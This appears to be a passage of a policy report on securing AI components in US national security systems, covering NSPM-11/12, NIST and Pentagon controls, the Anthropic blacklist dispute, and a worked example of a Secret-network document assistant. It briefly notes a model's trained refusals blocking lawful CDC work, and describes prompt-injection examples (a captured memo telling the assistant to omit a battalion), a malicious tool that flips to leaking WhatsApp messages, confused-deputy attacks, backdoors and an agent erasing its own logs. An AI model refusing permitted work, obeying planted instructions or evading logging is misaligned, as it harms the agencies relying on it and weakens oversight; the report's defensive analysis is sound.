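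A requirement can also set a result and leave the method to the agency. For example, it might demand that planted instructions succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. Such a requirement means little unless someone also specifies the test, because an agency could pass by choosing a weak attacker. Recent Gemini models met the 1% standard against old attacks but fell far short of it against Google DeepMind's team of attacking agents. President Trump's NSPM-11 leaves agencies even more room, since it defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied conditions but does not set the level.

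### Who has to comply

The same safeguard can be optional in one document and compulsory in another.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **NSA information sheet** | Nobody, unless a binding document adopts it | NSA |
| **NIST baseline or overlay** | Agencies with NSS, if it counts as a standard and the CNSS has not decided otherwise | NIST, or the CNSS for NSS |
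| **CNSS directive** | Agencies that own or operate NSS | CNSS |
| **National Manager emergency directive** | The agency that receives it | National Manager |
| **Contract term** | The parties to the contract | The parties, by agreement |
| **Statute** | Whomever Congress names | Congress |

The CNSS can issue orders to a single agency as well as rules for all NSS. In NSPM-12, the White House let the committee require any lawful action against a known or reasonably suspected threat or weakness. Agencies must comply, but NSPM-12 created no separate penalty for those that don't. The committee relies on its members' existing powers, such as the Secretary of War's authority over his department.

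The National Manager can issue emergency directives without the committee if the danger to NSS is substantial, or if there is intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to target them. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign service had planted a backdoor in an image model that several agencies use, the National Manager could order each agency to disconnect the model, including any copy that a contractor runs for the agency. Emergency directives are less suitable for a general weakness such as prompt injection.

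President Trump specified that no measure under NSPM-12 may "impede the conduct or support" of the activities of the Department of War or the intelligence agencies. Read literally, this would excuse them from any safeguard that slowed their work. Officials probably read it more narrowly, since otherwise the committee's directives would hardly bind the agencies that run most of the important systems. But an agency reluctant to adopt a safeguard could still cite the literal wording.

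Contract terms can bind people whom the committee cannot. The rules for NSS do not cover a developer's own training machines, but the developer can agree in a contract with an agency to screen its training data. If the developer breaks that agreement, the agency can end the contract, although it may hesitate if it depends on the model. The agency has no such contract with someone who posts a free model online.

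### NIST's standards as the floor

NSPM-12 requires every NSS to match or exceed the protection level of NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the CNSS provides otherwise. This default matters most on subjects where the CNSS has no rule. If NIST issued a standard for guarding model weights, for example, agencies with NSS would have to meet it there. If the CNSS had adapted the standard for NSS, the CNSS version would apply.

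NIST's standards set a minimum that the CNSS can raise or lower. It could require stronger protection for model weights trained on intelligence reports, or exempt a missile's computer from a standard written for office networks. For commercial cryptography, CNSS Policy 15 or interim guidance from the National Manager already replaces NIST's standards.

It is less clear which NIST publications count as standards, since many are guidelines or reports. The baselines of controls evidently count, because President Trump let the committee adapt "NIST-prescribed baselines" in the same passage. He did not mention overlays or profiles, the two forms NIST has chosen for its main work on AI security.

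An overlay specifies which controls an agency is to use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls, with supplemental guidance, made by tailoring a baseline. NIST's COSAiS project is to produce five overlays for AI, covering generative AI such as language models, predictive AI such as the launcher classifier, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

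NIST originally aimed to release the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked for comments by 13 February. On 20 October it renamed the project COSIS to comply with the order on "Super Intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the original concept paper and that outline. NIST has therefore made the least visible progress on language models and agents, the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

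The Cyber AI Profile, now the Cyber SI Profile, is broader and less specific. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, resisting attacks that use AI, and using AI for defense. The preliminary draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is organized by the outcomes an organization should achieve. An agency might use the profile to decide that it needs to know where each of its models came from, then use an overlay to choose the controls for finding out.

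NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* gives its status as "Reviewing Comments", and the next step is another draft. So the minimum requirements for an AI component currently consist mostly of controls that NIST wrote for computer systems in general. The CNSS can issue its own AI standard without waiting for NIST.

Even finished overlays might not bind anyone automatically. NIST calls them guidelines and has told organizations they may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. An agency could therefore argue that the overlays are not a standard. The committee could settle the question by adopting them in a directive.

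### The Pentagon's list of optional controls

The Department of Defense's July 2025 tailoring guide contains a long list of controls matched to attacks on AI. NIST has not yet finished a comparable list. But the department calls the guide's contents "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets those responsible for each system select the controls that are appropriate and feasible. The guide does not apply to systems that were already in operation, though the department wants organizations to use it in their annual reviews of controls.

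The Pentagon's systems must still start from the baseline in CNSS Instruction 1253 and have an authorization to operate. Because the guide draws its controls from that instruction, it may recommend a control that a system's baseline already requires. The system's owner can leave out such a control only with a recorded reason, but can decide not to add a control outside the baseline.

Two teams could therefore follow the guide and end up with very different protection. One might add a dozen controls against poisoned data to its launcher classifier, while another might judge most of them infeasible and add two. Both could be right if the second team had trained its model entirely on the agency's own photographs, but the second team might also have added fewer controls to meet a deadline.

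This means the guide at most requires considering AI attacks, without setting a minimum level of protection against them. The discretion is well justified because a classifier on a drone and an agent that sends messages need different safeguards. But an authorizing official who wants a minimum has to set it, for instance by refusing to approve any agent that can send messages without a person's consent.

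The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software also made part of the guide compulsory for some developers' AI tools, although the guide's text did not change. The instruction is hard to apply because a tool's owner can meet much of the guide by choosing controls and explaining the choice. Officials enforcing it will need to know which controls the department considers essential, but the guide leaves that question to the owners.

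### Section 1513 and contractors

Congress dealt with contractors separately. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover risks including data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and disloyal insiders. The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's procurement regulations, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

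The rules under Section 1513 could help protect a model before it becomes part of an NSS. They cover the trained weights, the source code, the training data and the software that the developer uses to evaluate the model. But they bind companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI, so a developer that sells its model through another contractor may not be covered unless the Pentagon extends the terms to subcontractors.

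Congress wanted the requirements to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. Contractors with the most capable systems, which skilled attackers want most, would face the strictest rules and need protection similar to that of a national security system. Requirements must also fit the task. A company that only stores a model might have to guard the file and the building, while one that trains models would also have to check its data. The Secretary also has to weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development.

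That last duty leaves him wide discretion. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed, given Secretary Hegseth's January memo, and argue that Congress may have to press for a rigorous analysis. If a safeguard delays a model by a month, the department can measure that delay much more easily than it can estimate the chance that the safeguard would have stopped a theft.

Section 1513 also sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The framework is meant to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's existing program for checking contractors' security. Congress provided for that program in the fiscal 2020 authorization act, but the Pentagon finalized it only in the autumn of 2025. The only firm date in section 1513 was 16 June 2026, when a progress report to Congress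 was due. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report, the framework or a proposed rule, so contractors cannot yet tell what they will have to do.

### Whether suppliers may keep control of a deployed model

NSPM-11 contains one contractual minimum that companies and officials have already fought over. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no one can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that this policy will become contract terms.

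President Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The requirement is for a specific result, and it is strict because it covers what a company could do, not only what it does. A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model, but the supplier would still be able to do so. It is unclear whether the exception for government approval covers switching a system off or only modifying it. If it covers only modification, a supplier could not keep an emergency switch even if the agency wanted it to have one.

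The memorandum came three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

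**Loss of the model would harm a mission.** This premise is the easiest to accept. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports the Justice Department's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations. A warning center that lost its model during an attack might have no time to install another. The argument is weaker for a tool that drafts routine memos, and NSPM-11 accordingly refers to systems that people depend on for their missions. But a supplier's bankruptcy or a server room fire could also cut off a model that a mission depends on, so an agency needs a substitute whatever its contract provides.

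According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The evidence in court did not support an internal Pentagon memo's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

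The government's lawyers then emphasized a different danger, that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. Backdoors show that this is possible. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and a ban on interfering with deployed systems would not stop a company from building in a flaw before delivery. The premise that a supplier could interfere is much stronger when the supplier runs the model on its own servers, because it may be able to replace the model or close the customer's account overnight.

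**The supplier might use that power.** The two courts that considered the dispute reached different results. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here", referring to their contract talks.

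On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, it held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might use the same method to block work the department considered authorized and necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.

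The courts differed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the second law as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because the words around "manipulate" all describe hostile or deceptive acts. The courts also disagreed on the facts, with the D.C. Circuit finding that the contract dispute, not the company's speech, had caused the designation.

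Trained refusals can unintentionally disrupt lawful work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. This is better evidence for the government's concern than the imagined remote switch. It also supports testing a model on the agency's own tasks before relying on it.

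The protection from a ban on supplier control outweighs its drawbacks, though the ban could slow repairs. If a company needs approval for each material change, a flaw may stay open while officials review the fix, and attackers now need very little time to exploit one. The National Law Review article raises a related concern that the logic of the D.C. Circuit's decision could turn any developer that can push out software updates into a supply chain risk, along with any online service that can cut off a customer for not paying.

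An agency can give approval in advance, for example by letting a supplier install urgent security fixes immediately, provided the supplier reports each one and the agency can reverse it. The clause may add little delay for the model itself, since the Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude. It mainly delays updates to the software around the model and to unclassified systems that suppliers normally update over the internet.

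Another objection is that the supplier would not notice if an intruder took over a national security analyst's account and misused the model. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because it could see how the attackers were using Claude, and it can sometimes intervene in the commercial version. In the version for national security customers, the safeguard records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

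Agencies have obvious reasons not to show classified prompts to a company, and these explain this loss more than NSPM-11 does, because watching a system is different from disabling it. The agency can do the monitoring itself if its own security staff receive the scores, read them and have the authority to suspend an account. That would preserve the protection without giving a supplier control.

The hardest objection to answer is that the government may treat a supplier's safety limits as interference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The paragraph of NSPM-11 that bans supplier control also requires AI to be reliable, so such a warning can serve the memorandum's purpose. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials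 argue that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

Supporters of the government reply that elected leaders and commanders should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology a mission depends on. This is a strong argument against letting a supplier veto an operation already under way, but it does not show that a supplier must sell a model for every purpose, or that an agency should ignore the supplier's evidence about where the model fails.

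Written limits on use also do not by themselves give a supplier the power to stop an operation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its terms on the Pentagon's systems. An agency can reject such terms and choose another supplier before it comes to depend on the model. If it accepts them, it can still meet most of NSPM-11's demand by keeping its own copy of the weights, controlling when updates take effect and having a tested substitute ready. A refusal trained into the model is harder to deal with because the agency's copy will contain it too.

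Neither court ruled on NSPM-11's demand. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

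## Security controls for an AI component, from design to retirement

An agency that keeps its own copy of a model is also responsible for protecting it. The Pentagon's July 2025 tailoring guide is probably the most detailed public list of controls for this, though its suggestions are mostly optional. The Pentagon has since announced a replacement for the risk framework that the guide supports, but its chief information officer lists the guide in a public library under the department's new name.

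### What a model inherits from its infrastructure

An authorization to operate covers everything inside a system's authorization boundary. For an AI system, the Department of Defense includes both the model and the infrastructure it runs on, which consists of servers, storage, networks and hosting software. Only the infrastructure needs its own authorization. The team assesses the model separately and adds the findings to the file that the authorizing official reads. This evidence should cover where the model came from, how its developer trained it, the results of scans and tests, and the software components it contains.

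A team can usually add a model to an approved system without a new authorization, unless the risk has changed or the authorizing official wants one. This saves work because models change often. Judging whether the risk has changed is difficult. A new version of the same launcher classifier may barely change the risk, but a model that can call other programs changes it a great deal, even on the same server.

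The guide's tables mark whether each control applies to the infrastructure layer, the model or both, which helps a team see which controls the model can inherit. Door locks and contingency plans belong to the infrastructure, so a model on an approved server inherits them. The model's own controls include provenance (the record of where something came from) and media sanitization (erasing storage so that nobody can recover its contents).

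Least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires, is marked for both because the model inherits only part of it. The server can stop the model's software from opening another program's files, but someone still has to decide which reports the model may retrieve.

The model is also exposed to flaws in the infrastructure, so its developers need to know about them. After administrators fix a flaw, data scientists have to retest the model in case the fix changed how it runs.

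An AI system also needs a written agreement for its connections to systems outside the boundary. The agreement describes how the systems interact, partly so that network defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's. But an intruder who takes over an agent could also benefit, since defenders may ignore searches they expect the agent to make.

### The guide's threat tables

The department took its list of threats largely from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI maintained by the MITRE Corporation, and its controls from CNSS Instruction 1253. An appendix arranges both by phase, and many controls appear more than once.

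| Phase | Threats | Number of controls | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design and acquisition** | 1: supply chain compromise | 15 | Provenance |
| **Development** | 4: poisoning, unauthorized access, bad configuration, and use of stolen data to build a substitute model | About 200 | Integrity checks on software and information |
| **Deployment and use** | 23, including evasion, injection, model extraction and denial of service | About 120 | Least privilege |
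| **Monitoring** | 3: evasion, floods of junk data, and attacks that run up costs | 5 | Continuous monitoring |

The department did not match individual threats to controls. A single paragraph of advice covers all 23 deployment threats, recommending configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. An owner worried about evasion therefore can't look up which controls address it. Some of the listed threats are steps in an attack, such as "Verify Attack", and none deals specifically with the tools an agent can call.

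The division into phases can also mislead. The development table lists general event logging and software integrity checks, but the deployment table doesn't, though a deployed system needs both. Most owners would probably get them from the ordinary baseline. The department calls the appendix "a reasonable starting point", which seems fair. The NSA's information sheets explain better how individual safeguards work, but they don't link their advice to the controls in Instruction 1253, so an owner needs both the sheets and the appendix.

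### Design: knowing where the model and data came from

Agencies can most easily reject a bad supplier before they sign a contract, so the department wants security staff involved from the start and security standards written into contracts. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) adds that agencies should require the model's main developer to provide a threat model, which describes how attackers might target the system. NSA intended this guidance for NSS owners and defense companies that run AI built by someone else.

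The main control for data is a provenance record. In its 2025 data security sheet, the NSA recommends a signed, append-only database, in which staff can add entries but not change old ones. If a technician crops a set of launcher photographs, the database keeps the originals and stores the cropped versions as a new entry, with a note of the change and the technician's digital signature.

The record relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different code. Before each training run, software checks that the database is still authentic. If the check fails, the team stops the training and audits the whole database to find out what changed.

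A provenance record makes poisoning much easier to investigate, though it can't prevent it. If someone discovers that a contractor labeled launchers marked with yellow squares as trucks, the agency can find everything else that contractor labeled. If the agency also recorded which data went into which model, it can find every model it has to replace.

The record is much less useful for text from the web, because an accurate entry may show only that a sentence came from a stranger's website. The NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them. It advises organizations not to use web-crawled data if they can't check it properly. Few agencies could follow that advice and still use a large language model, so agencies mostly have to rely on the developer's assurances.

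### Development: isolation and integrity

In its 2024 sheet, the NSA recommends inspecting a newly acquired model in a separate, secure development zone before moving it onto the network where people work. Staff there can check the developer's signature, scan the file for hidden code and test how the model behaves. They then calculate a hash of the approved version and store it in a secure vault, away from the model, so that an intruder who replaces the model can't also replace the hash.

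If the agency trains or fine-tunes the model, the training environment needs similar protection. The Department of Defense suggests isolating it from other networks where appropriate, and also lists dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a change. A dishonest data scientist could then alter training labels only if a second person approved the change, either knowingly or through carelessness.

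Scans often find flaws that the team can't fix in time. If a serious flaw remains, the authorizing official must refuse to approve the system or record the reasons for accepting the risk. The Pentagon has a catalog of AI scanning tools for its teams, but these tools don't replace the ordinary scanners that check the servers.

The team also has to decide when the model stops learning. If it keeps learning in service, it can adapt to new conditions, but anyone who can give it data or feedback may be able to corrupt it. The NSA therefore wants that data and feedback handled as securely as the original training data. A model that has stopped learning avoids this risk but becomes less accurate as conditions change. The department advises setting the conditions for retraining before the system enters service. Otherwise, the team may have to decide in a hurry after the model has started to fail.

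### Deployment: limiting what a misled model can do

The advice on deployment has changed the most since 2024. The NSA's sheet from that year focused on protecting the model. It recommended running the model in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems), keeping the weights in a separate restricted zone and requiring two people to approve access to them. These measures make it harder to steal or alter a model, but they do little to limit what an unaltered model can do when it follows a planted instruction.

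Recent guidance focuses more on what a model is allowed to do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian government's cybersecurity center (ASD's ACSC) wrote with the NSA and other allied agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

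In a confused deputy attack, the attacker gets a more powerful program to do what the attacker can't do directly. The main defense is least privilege. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, so staff can see which agent acted and cut off one without stopping the rest. An agent's permissions should expire when the task ends, and the system should check them at every request, not only at startup. Agents must not be able to change their own permissions.

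Least privilege alone is not enough if an agent's job requires it to read hostile documents and use powerful tools. The agencies therefore suggest dividing the work among models. For example, one model could read an intercepted memo while another searches the agency's reports. The agencies call the roles "Reader", "Actuator" and "Orchestrator", and the orchestrator would typically assign work to the other two.

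NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers a common message format that Anthropic popularized in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. The NSA warns that MCP's adoption has outpaced its security. Authentication is optional, and the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. In one case, a connection to the code-sharing site GitHub gave tools access to all of a user's projects, so a malicious tool could copy private material into a public project.

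The NSA recommends grouping tools by the classification of the data they handle and keeping sensitive data on local servers. Each tool should run in its own sandbox, and the system should treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if staff have vetted the tool. Messages can carry a signature and an expiry time so that an intruder can't alter a command or resend it later.

An approved list of tools has to specify versions as well as names. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious one. The malicious tool gave harmless instructions when the user installed it, but after its second use it gave instructions that made the assistant reveal WhatsApp messages. An agency that checked only names would have missed the switch. It could catch the switch by storing a hash of each approved tool and its description and blocking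 the tool if either changed.

Some actions, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network, also need a person's approval. The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators decide which ones, since a misled agent could easily judge its own action harmless. People will probably approve requests without much scrutiny if an agent makes 200 a day, so designers should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

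### Monitoring: logs, drift and rollback

Ordinary logs record who opened a file and when, but investigators reconstructing an attack on an AI tool also need to know what the model read and what it did next. The NSA recommends recording every call to a model or tool, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The ASD's ACSC guidance adds that agents should not be able to write to the logs, because a misled agent could then erase the record of its actions.

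These logs are a target. On an intelligence network, they would show what each analyst was investigating, so they need at least as much protection as the reports. They can also grow too large for anyone to read, and the Department of Defense warns that adversaries may flood an AI system with junk data or queries to make monitoring more expensive.

Drift monitoring compares the data a model now receives with the data it learned from. Suppose the share of satellite images labeled as trucks jumps from 20% to 45% in a week. Snow may have confused the classifier, an adversary may have covered its launchers, or there may be more trucks. A person has to look at a sample of the images to find out which. A language model has no equally simple number to watch, but its owners could regularly have it summarize a fixed set of documents and compare the results with summaries that analysts have approved.

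If an update makes the model worse, the team needs to return quickly to the last version that worked. Containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, make this rollback easier. The team should restore the model's instructions and tool settings along with its weights, because an old model may behave unpredictably with new tools. A rollback can't undo actions the model has already taken, such as sending a message, or remove a backdoor that was already in the old version.

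Authorizing officials can accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but the department requires them to document and justify the decision. Going without monitoring may be reasonable for a classifier on a small drone with no spare computing power, but it is hard to justify for an agent on a server. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is stricter about agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it says an agent isn't ready for use if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

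### Retirement: erasing weights and data

The Pentagon's guide has a short section on retirement but no threat table for it. The section lists what teams must account for, including the model's data, weights, test results and containers. In the cloud, teams destroy the encryption keys, which makes the stored data unreadable. For physical storage devices, they must follow the NSA's procedures for erasure and destruction.

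Because models can memorize their training data, weights fine-tuned on Secret reports must be protected as carefully as the reports. So must the copies the team keeps for rollback, and someone has to track each copy from the day it is made.

Teams may also need to remove information from a model still in service. For example, someone might mistakenly add a Top Secret report to a collection on a Secret network. If the model only looks up reports in a searchable store, staff can delete the report, its entry in the search index and any logs that quote it. If they have already trained the model on the report, they can't simply delete it from the weights, and the safest course is to erase that version and restore one from before the mistake. Keeping secrets in a searchable store is usually safer than training a model on them.

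### Example: a document assistant on a Secret network

In a hypothetical agency, an AI assistant helps 400 analysts find and summarize documents on a Secret network, which handles information at the middle of the three US classification levels. The agency bought a commercial language model and runs it on its own servers, with no internet connection. The documents include the agency's reports and material captured from foreign forces.

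The assistant's security category is high for confidentiality because it can search thousands of Secret reports at once. It is also high for integrity because a false summary could influence a military operation. Availability can be low because analysts can still search for and read documents without the assistant.

The agency also has to decide how to classify the assistant's answers. The NSA recommends giving output the same classification as the input, which is a sensible default. But combining Secret reports can produce a Top Secret answer, so analysts need a way to flag such answers and have them reclassified.

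The assistant's boundary contains the model's servers, the weights, the software that retrieves documents, the search index, the logs and the page where analysts type their questions. The document archive and the service that checks analysts' identities are separate systems, so connecting the assistant to them requires agreements.

The assistant inherits guarded rooms, encrypted disks, staff screening and network defenses from the data center, but no controls over how the developer trained the model or how the model responds to a planted instruction. The data center is already authorized, but an assistant that can search the whole archive changes the risk enough to require a new authorization.

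**Inputs and tools.** The inputs are analysts' questions, agency reports, captured documents, the assistant's standing instructions and updates from the developer. The assistant's three tools let it search the archive, open a document and save a draft in the analyst's folder. It can't send messages, run code, or change or delete documents in the archive.

**Controls.** The team might select the ten controls below. The codes come from the NIST catalog.

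| Control | Threat it addresses | Minimum or tailoring | New to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record for the model and its updates (SR-4) | A model from an unknown or dishonest source | Minimum | Partly |
| Signature check on delivery and hash check at each load (SI-7) | Tampering with the weights | Minimum | No |
| Inspection on an isolated machine, then use in a sandbox (CM-7(6)) | Malicious code in the model file | Minimum | No |
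| Searches limited to what the analyst may read (AC-3, AC-6) | Access to reports beyond the analyst's permissions | Minimum | No |
| Approved list of tools and versions (CM-7(5)) | A misled model using a dangerous or altered tool | Minimum for models with tools | No |
| Separate model for captured documents (AC-4, AC-5) | Prompt injection | Tailoring | Mostly |
| Logs that the assistant can't alter (AU-2, AU-9) | Misuse that nobody notices | Minimum | Partly |
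| Source links and a classification label on every answer (AC-16) | False summaries and mislabeled secrets | Tailoring | Partly |
| Previous version ready to restore (CM-2(3)) | A faulty or corrupted update | Minimum | No |
| Erasure of weights, index and copies at retirement (MP-6) | Recovery of secrets from old storage | Minimum | Partly |

The eight minimum controls address threats to almost any AI component that is on a classified network or uses tools. Assessors can check the controls without long debate. For example, they can alter one byte of a test copy of the model and see whether the system refuses to load it. Most also require few resources compared with the harm they prevent.

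Using a separate model for captured documents is tailoring because the need for it depends on what the assistant reads. A tool that reads only the agency's maintenance records would gain little from a second model. Similarly, source links are useful for written answers but would be meaningless for a launcher classifier. An agency could still set a broader minimum requirement that no model may both read untrusted documents and take consequential actions without a person's approval. Each team could then choose how to meet it.

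Suppose an analyst opens a captured memo containing a hidden instruction to leave the second battalion out of the summary and to find and add every report about a certain bridge. With two separate models, the one that reads the memo can't search for the reports. It can only pass the second model a form with names, dates and places, and software rejects any entry that is too long or has the wrong format.

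The form probably blocks the instruction about the bridge, although a short instruction could get through disguised as a name. The second model might also read the instruction if an agency report quoted the memo. Even then, it could retrieve only reports the analyst was allowed to read, and it could save them only in the analyst's folder. But the first model might leave out the second battalion. None of the ten controls reliably prevents that, and a source link doesn't help an analyst notice something missing.

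**Remaining risk.** The authorizing official would have to accept that some summaries will be wrong and that a model with a valid signature could still contain a hidden backdoor. A disloyal analyst could also use the assistant to find secrets faster in reports they are already allowed to read. Limits and alerts on unusual numbers of searches would help, but a patient insider could search slowly enough to avoid triggering them. The official might approve the assistant on the condition that analysts read the original document before relying on a summary in a finished report, and ban its use for urgent warnings, when analysts would not have time to check the original.

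Even this cautious design goes against part of the allied guidance, which advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", because searching Secret reports is sensitive. The agency could comply more closely by letting analysts run the searches themselves and using the model only to summarize what they select. This would be somewhat less convenient, but the model could no longer choose what to retrieve. If the agency keeps the automatic searches, the official should record why their value justifies departing from the advice.

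### Whether this is ordinary security renamed

Most of these controls are arguably ordinary security controls with new names. The ASD's ACSC guidance supports this view, calling AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and listing familiar prerequisites for agents, such as strong authentication and least privilege. Every control in the Pentagon's tables also comes from an existing catalog. In a concept paper quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST describes AI's risks as "distinct from traditional software" but plans to address them with "familiar SP 800-53 controls".

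The skeptic is right about many of the controls. Five of the ten in the example would be almost the same for a payroll program: integrity checks, sandboxing, access permissions, approved software lists and the ability to restore an earlier version. Staff who already manage these controls can probably do most of this work after some training.

Other controls still apply but need new methods. Provenance used to cover mainly software and hardware suppliers, but for AI it also has to cover millions of training examples. Logs have to record what a model read, not just which account opened a file. Erasing a database may leave its secrets in any model trained on it.

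Input validation changes the most. A payroll program can reject a birth date that contains letters, but the document assistant has to accept almost any text because its job is to read documents, and a planted instruction is valid text. The NSA recommended in 2024 that organizations validate and sanitize inputs against prompt injection, but the allied guidance now describes input controls as only a partial remedy. An assessor could truthfully report that the assistant has input validation even though it is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

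A few safeguards have no close equivalent in ordinary security, such as screening training data for poisoning, checking whether a model has drifted, and testing whether small changes to an image fool a classifier. Separating the model that reads hostile text from the one that uses tools builds on the old principle of separation of duties. Ordinary programs rarely need this separation because they don't process the text of documents they open as instructions. The NSA concluded in its 2026 sheet that agents create risks "that established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address".

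The objection is therefore a good reason to build AI security into existing procedures, but it does not justify leaving out AI-specific controls. The familiar controls are more mature, but they mostly protect the machines, files and accounts around the model. Two of the document assistant's most serious remaining risks, a false summary and a hidden backdoor, come from the model itself. If the agency used only the familiar controls, the assistant could pass most of a security review with those two risks hardly examined.

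## Testing whether an AI system meets the minimum

An assessor could confirm in an afternoon that the hypothetical document assistant uses a separate model for captured documents. Testing whether the separation stops planted instructions takes longer, because someone has to write the instructions and try to get them past it.

A single test is good evidence that many ordinary controls work, because the software applies the same fixed rule each time. If a server refuses to load a model file after an assessor changes one byte, it will almost certainly refuse tomorrow as well. But a single test is very weak evidence about a language model, which may ignore a planted instruction in one memo and follow it in another, or respond differently to the same memo on two occasions.

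A control can also work as designed and still fail to provide protection. The assistant may log every search correctly, but this won't stop a disloyal analyst if nobody reads the logs. Assessors could test this by having a colleague run 1,000 unusual searches and timing how long security staff take to react.

### Testing terms

US agencies often refer to test, evaluation, verification and validation as TEVV. Testing means running the system under known conditions and recording what happens, for instance by giving an AI assistant 500 memos to summarize. Evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough for the mission. Verification means checking the system against its written specification, and validation means checking that it meets users' needs where they will use it. The assistant could pass verification because every summary is under 200 words and has a source link, as specified,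 but fail validation because it keeps omitting the troop numbers that analysts need.

Red-teaming is an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* treats it as one part of AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which is itself part of established software testing. CISA uses the term only for third-party evaluations. NIST's definition, which appears in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), requires only that the attackers be authorized and organized to imitate an adversary. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' blind spots, but developers know more about the system. An agency would probably learn most from outsiders who have the design documents.

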